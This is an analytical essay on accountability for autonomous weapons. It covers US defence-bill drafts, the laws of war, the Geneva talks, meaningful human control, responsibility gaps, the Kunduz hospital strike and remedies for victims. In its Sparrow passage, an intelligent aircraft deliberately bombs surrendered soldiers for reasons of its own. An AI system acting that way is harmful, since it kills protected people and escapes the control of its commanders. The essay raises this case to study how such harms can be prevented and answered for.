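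O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that a provision Senator Mark Kelly added to the draft bill is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft still largely accepts the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also give more work to the department's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

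The House Armed Services Committee's draft was less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the department a year to update the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The new policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. This would be useful for governance, because it can otherwise be unclear who is responsible for a rule that several people wrote weeks earlier.

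The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the two drafts on 8 December. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final wording on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the drafts, so the committees' language is better evidence of what Congress was considering than of what the law will be.

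### What the laws of war require

The laws of war bind American commanders regardless of how the Pentagon words its policies. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the most detailed rules on attacks. The United States never ratified it but accepts several of its main rules as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters, military objects, and civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps that make it possible to follow these two rules. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful. The Protocol also obliges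 states to review whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon conducts such reviews under its own policies.

None of these rules mentions a loop or expressly requires a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* holds that the duties fall on people, not on weapons. On that view, a commander can comply by judging in advance that a particular weapon, used in a set area for a set time, will hit only lawful targets and won't do excessive harm.

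The International Committee of the Red Cross also holds that the duties fall on people and that only people can make these judgements. It draws the stricter conclusion that people must make them close enough to the attack for the facts to still be true. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use, which are the kind of limits a commander in a governance role sets.

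Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", without fixing their size. If a 12-hour patrol by ten vessels is a single attack, the commander's judgement at 18:00 might cover all of it. Somebody has to be able to vouch for each missile if each is a separate attack, at least through a rule that reliably fits it. The Protocol does limit how targets can be grouped, by forbidding the bombardment of a town as if several clearly separate military targets in it were one.

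"Feasible" is probably the most important word for a navy. When a missile is 31 seconds away, an officer can't feasibly find out anything more, so a well-tested rule is a reasonable precaution. If the target is a building on a list, someone could order a new satellite picture or compare the address with a public map. An attacker who skips such a check because the software has already approved the target can't easily claim to have done everything feasible. The legal test therefore tends to agree with the earlier comparison of error rates about when to use rules and when to use human decisions, although it doesn't depend on which makes fewer mistakes.

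Proportionality is harder to settle in advance. A commander can cap the civilian harm a strike may cause, but the strike's military advantage can change after the cap is set. A missile boat becomes a less valuable target once it has fired all its missiles, so harm that was acceptable at 18:00 may be excessive by midnight. Software could adjust for that particular change if someone had anticipated it.

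The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet when the weapon is out of contact. If a hospital ship enters the patrol area after the link drops, nobody ashore can intervene. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must keep a person able to intervene or need only use that ability if it exists. The hypothetical patrol's orders avoid most of the problem, because a vessel without a link may fire only at incoming missiles, which are very unlikely to become unlawful targets.

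### Talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles. One says that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability can't be transferred to machines. This principle isn't legally binding, and a country can accept it without giving a person any particular task.

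The UN set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty, but there is still no treaty. Just Security judged in July that the talks had made modest progress but had missed their main goals, partly because countries disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A draft the experts discussed in 2025 would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which seems to combine the American term with the one its critics prefer.

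The scope of a ban can depend heavily on how it defines the weapons. In a 2018 paper for the talks, China described the weapons it was worried about as ones that, among other things, no person could stop once they had started. A ban using that definition would leave out almost any weapon with an off switch.

The United States and China came closer to a shared statement in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details,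 and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

Taken literally, Bessent's version would go further than Directive 3000.09, which never says "always". It would also be very hard to apply, because "involved" could describe an officer who approves every launch or an official who approved the software two years earlier. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a much narrower promise, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that in writing, so each side can quote it to the other.

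### The case for meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" became popular among campaigners in 2013 as a standard for all weapons. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt it for AI used in targeting and to stop using loop language altogether.

The main argument is that being in the loop requires no minimum quality of human review. An officer who checks a target for 20 seconds is as much in the loop as one who studies it for an hour. This encourages what DiNapoli, borrowing a phrase from other legal scholars, calls slapping a human into the process. Focusing on the loop also obscures the role of the people who trained, tested and bought the system long before anyone used it.

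It is also hard to say where the loop is, as the example of the AMRAAM missile showed. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, compared a pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft to someone "calling plays" in football. One could describe that pilot as in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers someone who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

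DiNapoli doesn't think the change would be radical. People could establish meaningful control in various ways and at different stages of a system's life, and the department already applies something like this standard in a disjointed way. Its tests, training, legal reviews and rules of engagement do look like parts of such a standard.

American officials have long objected to the term "meaningful human control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, they argued that control over a weapon is different from judgement over the use of force. An operator might control every function of a weapon but would exercise hardly any judgement if they reflexively pressed a button to approve whatever it recommended. A person can also exercise judgement while giving up control, as a pilot does during a catapult launch to get the intended result.

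This is a good objection to equating control with manual steering, but DiNapoli's version doesn't demand manual steering. Supporters of meaningful control would also say that the button-presser's control isn't meaningful. The difference is that "appropriate" has no minimum. An official can decide that very little judgement is appropriate in a given case, whereas meaningful control always requires the knowledge, time and power to affect the outcome.

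A minimum standard for human control would rule out some bad arrangements that the word "appropriate" might allow. The officers who approved Lavender's targets could refuse them but lacked knowledge and took little time, and the reviewers of the school in Minab also lacked knowledge. But someone would have to define the minimum for very different weapons, and a definition strict enough to prevent careless approvals might also prohibit ships' automatic defenses. Letting people exercise control earlier avoids this problem, provided they know enough about the conditions in which the weapon will fire.

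### Which standards can a governance role meet?

| Standard | Could limits set in advance satisfy it? | When they might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after senior review or under an exemption | The commander uses the weapon outside the approved conditions |
| NSPM-11's "controllability" | Yes, with monitoring and a means of correction | Nobody can reach the weapon |
| Senate committee's June draft | Probably, if people supervise and can stop it | Supervision is only nominal, or the link is down |
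| Laws of war | Often, for distinctive targets such as missiles | Another check was feasible, or the facts have changed |
| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | Unclear | "Involved" means approval of each decision |
| Meaningful human control, in DiNapoli's sense | Yes, if people knew enough and could affect the outcome | Nobody could foresee how the weapon would behave |

The missile rule in the invented patrol would probably pass most of these tests while the vessels are in contact with shore, because it covers a narrow class of objects, it expires at 06:00, and two people can suspend it. The jammed vessel is a harder case. It can still fire two interceptors while staying within the limits of its orders, as the directive requires, but the Senate draft would also require that people be able to intervene, and nobody ashore can. If Congress adopted that requirement and officials read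 it strictly, the Navy would need an exception for self-defence or would have to accept that an enemy could disarm its vessels by jamming them.

Automated weapons that strike a list of buildings over a day might count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person selected each target, and so escape senior review. The laws of war would still require the commander to verify the buildings as far as feasible and to stop a strike if it became apparent that one now sheltered civilians. The directive thus sets stricter requirements for a new autonomous weapon that picks out enemy ships at sea than for an old target list, although the list may put far more civilians at risk.

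## Who is accountable when nobody made the individual decision?

"Accountability" can mean moral blame, criminal liability, military discipline, or a state's duty to explain what happened and compensate the victims. Each has different requirements, so an accident can end an officer's career and oblige a government to pay compensation even when prosecutors have nobody to charge.

| Kind | Who can bear it | What it requires | What may follow |
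|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A person, and perhaps a group | Enough control to have acted otherwise, and knowledge of the risk or a careless failure to find out | Criticism, remorse, an apology |
| Criminal liability for a war crime | A person | Intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness | Trial and prison |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | Negligence or poor judgement, and sometimes only holding the post | Reprimand, retraining, loss of command |
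| A state's duty to answer | A state | That its forces caused the harm and, for a legal duty to compensate, that they broke the law | Explanation, payment, rebuilding |

A war crime conviction requires more than proof that someone helped cause a death. As Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, prosecutors must also prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard when a weapon behaves unpredictably. Dereliction of duty, a lesser offence in American military law, requires only negligence. A state can be held responsible without proof of anyone's mental state. Since 1907 the Hague rules on land warfare have made a state responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do.

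Moving people from deciding to governing therefore affects blame and criminal liability most, because someone in a governance role rarely knows about the particular person a weapon will kill. It makes little difference to what the state owes.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because none had enough knowledge or control. The phrase comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, an article about learning machines in general. The argument has four steps:

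1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do in a given case.
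4. So neither can justly answer for it. Society won't give up such machines, and will have to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars. If a technician on Earth steers it into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. But the vehicle might instead learn from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and drive into the hole by itself. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the machine gathered the misleading data on Mars.

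The third step is the weak one, because people can know a lot about a risk without being able to predict a single case. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run well doesn't rule out errors. But surgeons and artillery officers act on statistical knowledge all the time, and people blame them for taking bad risks. A commander who knows that a vessel's software mislabels one boat in 50 can't tell which boat it will mislabel, but can still decide whether to arm the vessel. Many weapons also run software that doesn't learn in use, so testers can at least study the version that will be deployed.

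Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. In his example, an intelligent aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about the facts and has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much respect, and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

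Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers aren't to blame if they disclosed the machine's limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming the commanding officer is unfair if the machine chose the target itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. Sparrow concludes that sending such machines to war is unethical.

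Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that go astray. The responsibility gap arises only when a machine acts on ends of its own, which a Phalanx gun doesn't do. Sparrow also accepts that nobody may be to blame for an occasional accident, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

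In the same article, Sparrow imagines a case closer to current practice, in which a fighter pilot relies on a computer to interpret the radar and mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer marks an aircraft wrongly and the pilot fires, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't settle who is accountable when the approver depends on a machine for the facts.

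### Ways to close the gap

The simplest reply is that commanders answer for what they deploy. Sparrow thinks this would punish them for decisions they didn't control. But one can blame a commander for accepting a risk even if the commander didn't choose the victim. Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers, who have enough independence to escape their commander's control but too little maturity to be held responsible. The comparison also weakens his argument, because nearly everyone blames the adults who send children to fight, and recruiting children under 15 is a war crime.

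This reply fails if the commander had no way to know about the risk. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a machine later does. That guarantees that somebody has to answer, and it may make the person more careful before signing. But signing doesn't give the person knowledge or control, so it can't make them guilty of a death they couldn't have prevented. The proposal suits discipline and public office better than criminal law. Even in those settings, a general about to retire could sign with little to lose.

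Groups and states can be responsible too, and they may know things that none of their members can act on alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jammed vessel has a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting an innocent boat on any one patrol. A commander who sends out one patrol could reasonably call a sinking very bad luck. A navy that sends out 4,000 should expect two sinkings, and has an 86 per cent chance of at least one, so it can't call them unforeseeable. The people who approved the whole programme accepted those deaths without knowing where or when they would happen.

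Assigning duties in advance also helps. Often nobody knew about a fault because nobody had the job of looking for it. If a test official has a duty to try the software in heavy spray, then not knowing how it behaves in spray is that official's failure. Some harms for which nobody seemed accountable then become cases of ordinary negligence. No duty can make people foresee what careful testing wouldn't have revealed, so a small gap in accountability remains.

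### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who doesn't deserve it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of Elish's cases. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks, but newspapers reported "human error", meaning error by the operators.

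In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers watching autopilots fly. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under such a rule, only the pilot can officially fail. The Pentagon requires that the operator of an operator-supervised weapon be able to stop an engagement in time, and investigators could similarly find that the weapon met this condition but the operator was too slow.

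Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public learned of the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. Elish expects operators to become "crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which they had some chance to act. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving.

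Of the three military roles, the supervisor on the loop seems most exposed to blame. The supervisor's only contribution is a failure to intervene, but the veto looks like control on paper, even if there is only half a second to use it. Approvers at least did something to cause the strike, although an approver who had 20 seconds and no access to the intelligence is nearly as badly placed. A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that such approval mainly provides a name for the review afterwards, and that responsibility should move towards the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do.

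People in governance roles are further from individual decisions and usually senior, so they are more likely to escape blame than to take too much of it. The exception is a junior officer whom headquarters has told to accept a risk. The Navy wants to push risk decisions to the lowest level. A lieutenant who approves a software update under a deadline, without seeing the fault reports, would be a crumple zone, taking too much of the blame for a system they governed only in name.

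### Commanders, captains and machines

Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. The doctrine now usually requires that the commander had effective control over the offenders, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, stress that the commander needn't share the subordinate's guilty state of mind.

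Under command responsibility, a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime, but the subordinate must have had a guilty mind, which a machine doesn't have. If an autonomous vessel sinks a fishing boat by mistake, it has committed no crime for which its commander could be guilty. The commander's duty to punish is meaningless for a machine, but the duty to prevent has a fairly obvious equivalent, which is to suspend the weapon and correct it.

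Jenks and Roff think the doctrine will have to shift. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting both it and the rules on accessories to a crime. *Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) give a good reason to think some adaptation is possible. In discussing autonomous cyber weapons, they note that people still program and deploy a weapon, and can supervise it, however autonomous it is.

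But replacing "subordinate" with "weapon" would change the doctrine considerably. Today, a commander who should have known about a crime can be convicted because a subordinate intended to commit it. Without that subordinate, the commander's offence is carelessness with a dangerous tool. A legislature could make that a crime, as many have with careless driving, though it would be odd to call it a "war crime".

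A Navy captain's duty is stricter, but the consequences of failing in it are milder. Navy Regulations, as set out in the U.S. Navy's *The Commanding Officer*, make the captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" unless a competent authority or another regulation limits it. Captains may delegate details, but doing so "shall in no way relieve" them of responsibility for the safety and efficiency of the command. This responsibility does not depend on a crime, intent or knowledge, so a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground can still lose the command.

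The same regulation makes a captain's authority "commensurate" with this responsibility, but software makes that harder to maintain. A captain can train a poor lookout or remove one from the watch, but can't retrain a contractor's neural network and may not even know which version is running. If the Navy keeps captains absolutely responsible but gives other people authority over the software, its regulations will make captains crumple zones, who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

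On an uncrewed vessel, it is also unclear who the captain is. The rule covers officers in charge too, so it could apply to a commander ashore, but the Navy would need to say so before the vessel sails. Its tradition hasn't always made clear who was accountable, even on crewed ships and without AI. In *What Happened to Command Accountability and Responsibility?*, cdrsalamander complains of blurred lines of authority in the 2017 collisions of two destroyers, the 2020 fire aboard the Bonhomme Richard and the 2021 fuel leak at Red Hill.

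### Kunduz, where people made every decision

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) was running in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The gunship was supporting Afghan troops and American special forces, and the intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. People chose the target, directed the aircraft and fired.

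MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to American officials, who entered them correctly on the no-strike list, but the crew couldn't readily consult the list in flight. They had taken off 69 minutes early without preparing properly, and one of the aircraft's main communications systems had failed on the way, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). The hospital roughly matched the description of the target and had no emblem easily visible at night.

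CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* puts the crew's first shots at about 2:08 a.m., MSF's first call to American officials at about 2:19, and the end of the attack at about 2:38. The message went through several headquarters before the commander on the ground realised what was happening and stopped the attack. The veto worked, but only 19 minutes after MSF's first call. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF counted 42.

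Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the inquiry, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Gen. John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, approved their findings in November 2015. The public received a redacted version, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the following April.

The investigators identified 16 people, including a general, whose conduct warranted consideration for disciplinary action. CENTCOM (2016) announced, without naming them, that their commanders had issued reprimands, removed one officer from command and ordered retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. Campbell had concluded that some of them failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but not that this amounted to a war crime, a label CENTCOM said typically applies to intentional acts. Courthouse News reported that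 John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong". MSF (2016) also rejected it, and thought the punishments were out of proportion to the harm.

The United States apologised, made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. But the military decided what to give, and MSF said that the victims could neither sue it nor claim compensation.

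The Kunduz case suggests that human decisions do not guarantee accountability. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, answers the argument that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap by comparing their mistakes with those people make. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that the concern is about people with little or no control over how the weapon selects targets. Heller's comparison is fair as far as criminal law goes, since 16 people came under scrutiny over Kunduz and none went to trial. Human decisions did have one advantage, because investigators could ask the crew what they had believed and why. That made it possible to discipline individuals and find the weak points. Afterwards, American aircraft in Afghanistan flew with the no-strike list already loaded.

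### The patrol sinks a fishing boat

Suppose the ten-vessel patrol makes a fatal mistake. At 02:35, the vessel that the enemy is jamming still hasn't received headquarters' order to suspend firing because of the spray, and it is authorized to fire interceptors for another five minutes. Its software joins radar echoes from waves and from an unlit fishing boat into a single track, and classifies the track as an incoming missile. The vessel has no record of the boat, so the rule about keeping clear of known ships doesn't prevent the shot. The interceptor finds no missile, homes in on the boat and kills four people.

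If the patrol had required human approval for every shot, the jamming would have blocked the request and the boat would have survived. We can compare the blame by supposing instead that the same false track appears at 02:05, before the jamming begins. With a human in the loop, an engagement officer sees the label and a score of 0.99, has about a minute to decide, and approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the vessel fires after ten seconds unless the watch supervisor, who is overseeing all ten vessels, vetoes the shot.

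| | In the loop, 02:05 | On the loop, 02:05 | Governance, 02:35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew what? | The officer knew the label and score, but not the fault | The supervisor had the same information for ten seconds | The technical officer knew of the fault; the commander knew that a jammed vessel could fire for 30 minutes |
| Who could have stopped the shot? | The officer, by refusing | The supervisor, by vetoing it in time | Nobody at that moment |
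| Who could have prevented it earlier? | The commander and the test official | The commander and the test official | The commander and the test official |
| Who would people probably blame first? | The officer | The supervisor | The commander |

The same two people could have prevented the accident in all three cases. The commander could have kept the patrol in port or ruled out firing in bad weather, and the test official could have insisted on trials in spray. The cases differ in whom people blame first. The advantage of governance is that this person had real control, although they made the decision eight and a half hours before anyone died.

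The commander's share of the blame depends on what the test report said. If it warned that nobody had tested the software in heavy spray, and the forecast predicted heavy spray, then sailing with the weapons armed was negligent. It might even have been reckless, which would make criminal liability more likely. If the report wrongly said that the software had passed those tests, most of the blame shifts to the test official, or to a contractor who hid a failure. The technical officer is to blame only if the signs of trouble were clear well before 02:10, while the order to suspend firing could still have reached the vessel.

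If everyone did their work well and careful tests would not have revealed the fault, then nobody deserves moral blame, and the responsibility gap is real. The Navy could still relieve the commander, because discipline can depend on the post rather than on personal fault, but it should admit that it is protecting a tradition and hasn't found a culprit.

Criminal conviction would be unlikely under any of the arrangements, since nobody meant to kill fishermen. A conviction is most plausible for an engagement officer who had a camera picture available and didn't bother to look at it. That creates a bad incentive, because officials who worry about prosecution might prefer a governance role to stay further from the facts that could convict them.

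The families' legal claim to compensation may also be weak. A state owes compensation by law when it has broken the law, and a mistake that people made after taking every feasible precaution may not break it. Better procedures in the Navy may therefore leave the families more dependent on voluntary payments.

### Secrecy on top of opacity

The families may never get as far as asking for money. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes national security AI as a "double black box". The outer box is the ordinary secrecy around national security, and the inner one is an AI system whose workings are hard to understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, *The Double Black Box*, 2025). The central question of Deeks's book, according to Patel (2025), is how to hold the executive branch accountable under these conditions.

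A journalist or a widow can't see inside the outer box, because the test report, the patrol's orders and the software's weaknesses are all classified. An admiral with every clearance can read all of these but may still be unable to see inside the inner box, because nobody can explain why the software identified a particular pattern of spray as a missile.

Secrecy and opaque software also make each other worse. Outside experts often find the faults in opaque software, and secrecy keeps them away. An office that can't explain an error may also find it convenient to classify the whole matter. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that spray causes false missile detections could make the vessels waste their interceptors. But the enemy gains nothing from learning who approved the software or whether anybody tested it in bad weather.

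At sea, deaths may stay hidden in the outer box even if nobody intends to conceal them. If the boat had no radio and nobody survived, the Navy itself might not know that it had killed four people, because its own vessel's log would record only an intercepted missile.

### Owners, logs, inquiries and payments

The simplest remedy is to record who made each decision that governs a weapon, including who certified this version, who set the 30-minute limit, and who judged the weather acceptable. Each person named should have had the authority to refuse. If the Navy names someone who lacks that authority or doesn't receive the fault reports, it is deliberately creating a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The Navy also has to keep these records when people change jobs, because the person who certified the software may have moved twice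 by the time it fails.

Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that even a complete trace of a machine's reasoning isn't enough for military accountability. It can show which data had the most weight in a recommendation, but it can't morally justify the act. On the patrol, the log would show that the object scored above 0.99, but not why that was high enough. The commander should therefore record the reasons for the threshold when setting it, including what harm to bystanders seemed acceptable. People are understandably reluctant to write that down, and if a navy punished every honest entry, commanders would soon stop recording their real reasons.

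Investigators need independence as well as records. The generals who investigated Kunduz came from outside Afghanistan, but they belonged to the same military as the forces they were investigating and submitted their report to those forces' commander. MSF wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under the Geneva Conventions' first protocol. The commission needs the consent of the party under investigation, which it will rarely get when an inquiry matters most. It was willing to investigate Kunduz, but MSF (2015) reported a month later that neither the American nor the Afghan government had consented, and by April 2016 the request was still unanswered.

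A more realistic option is a permanent American body outside the chain of command, with security clearances, its own technical staff and a duty to investigate any civilian death that an autonomous weapon may have caused. It could publish its findings on who knew what while withholding details of how to fool the radar. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers administrative accountability an overlooked part of this debate. Kunduz supports that view, because administrative measures were the only ones applied to individuals there, and they also changed how crews worked.

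Compensation doesn't need to wait until accountability is settled. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that victims lose their right to a remedy when nobody can identify the perpetrator or explain the decision, and looks to landmine law for a model. The comparison is good because a mine also kills long after the person who laid it has gone. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines calls on member states that can afford it to help survivors, who don't have to prove which soldier laid the mine. Matthias noted that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

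Under a no-fault scheme, the fishermen's families would have to show only that the patrol's weapon sank the boat. The Navy would hold most of the evidence, so it should have to hand over the relevant logs to a cleared adjudicator. Payments should come from the budget of the programme that fielded the vessels. In the earlier example of 4,000 patrols and two expected sinkings, suppose each sinking costs the programme $3 million. A $5 million software repair would then pay for itself within the next round of patrols, even if nobody could prove negligence.

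Payment could become a substitute for explanation. An armed force with a large budget could treat dead fishermen as a running cost, and a family might have to accept silence in return for a cheque. The scheme should forbid that condition and leave the inquiry and any disciplinary case open after the money is paid. Sparrow's point about relatives applies even when nobody is guilty. They are owed the name of the person who accepted the risk and an explanation of why that person thought it was worth taking.
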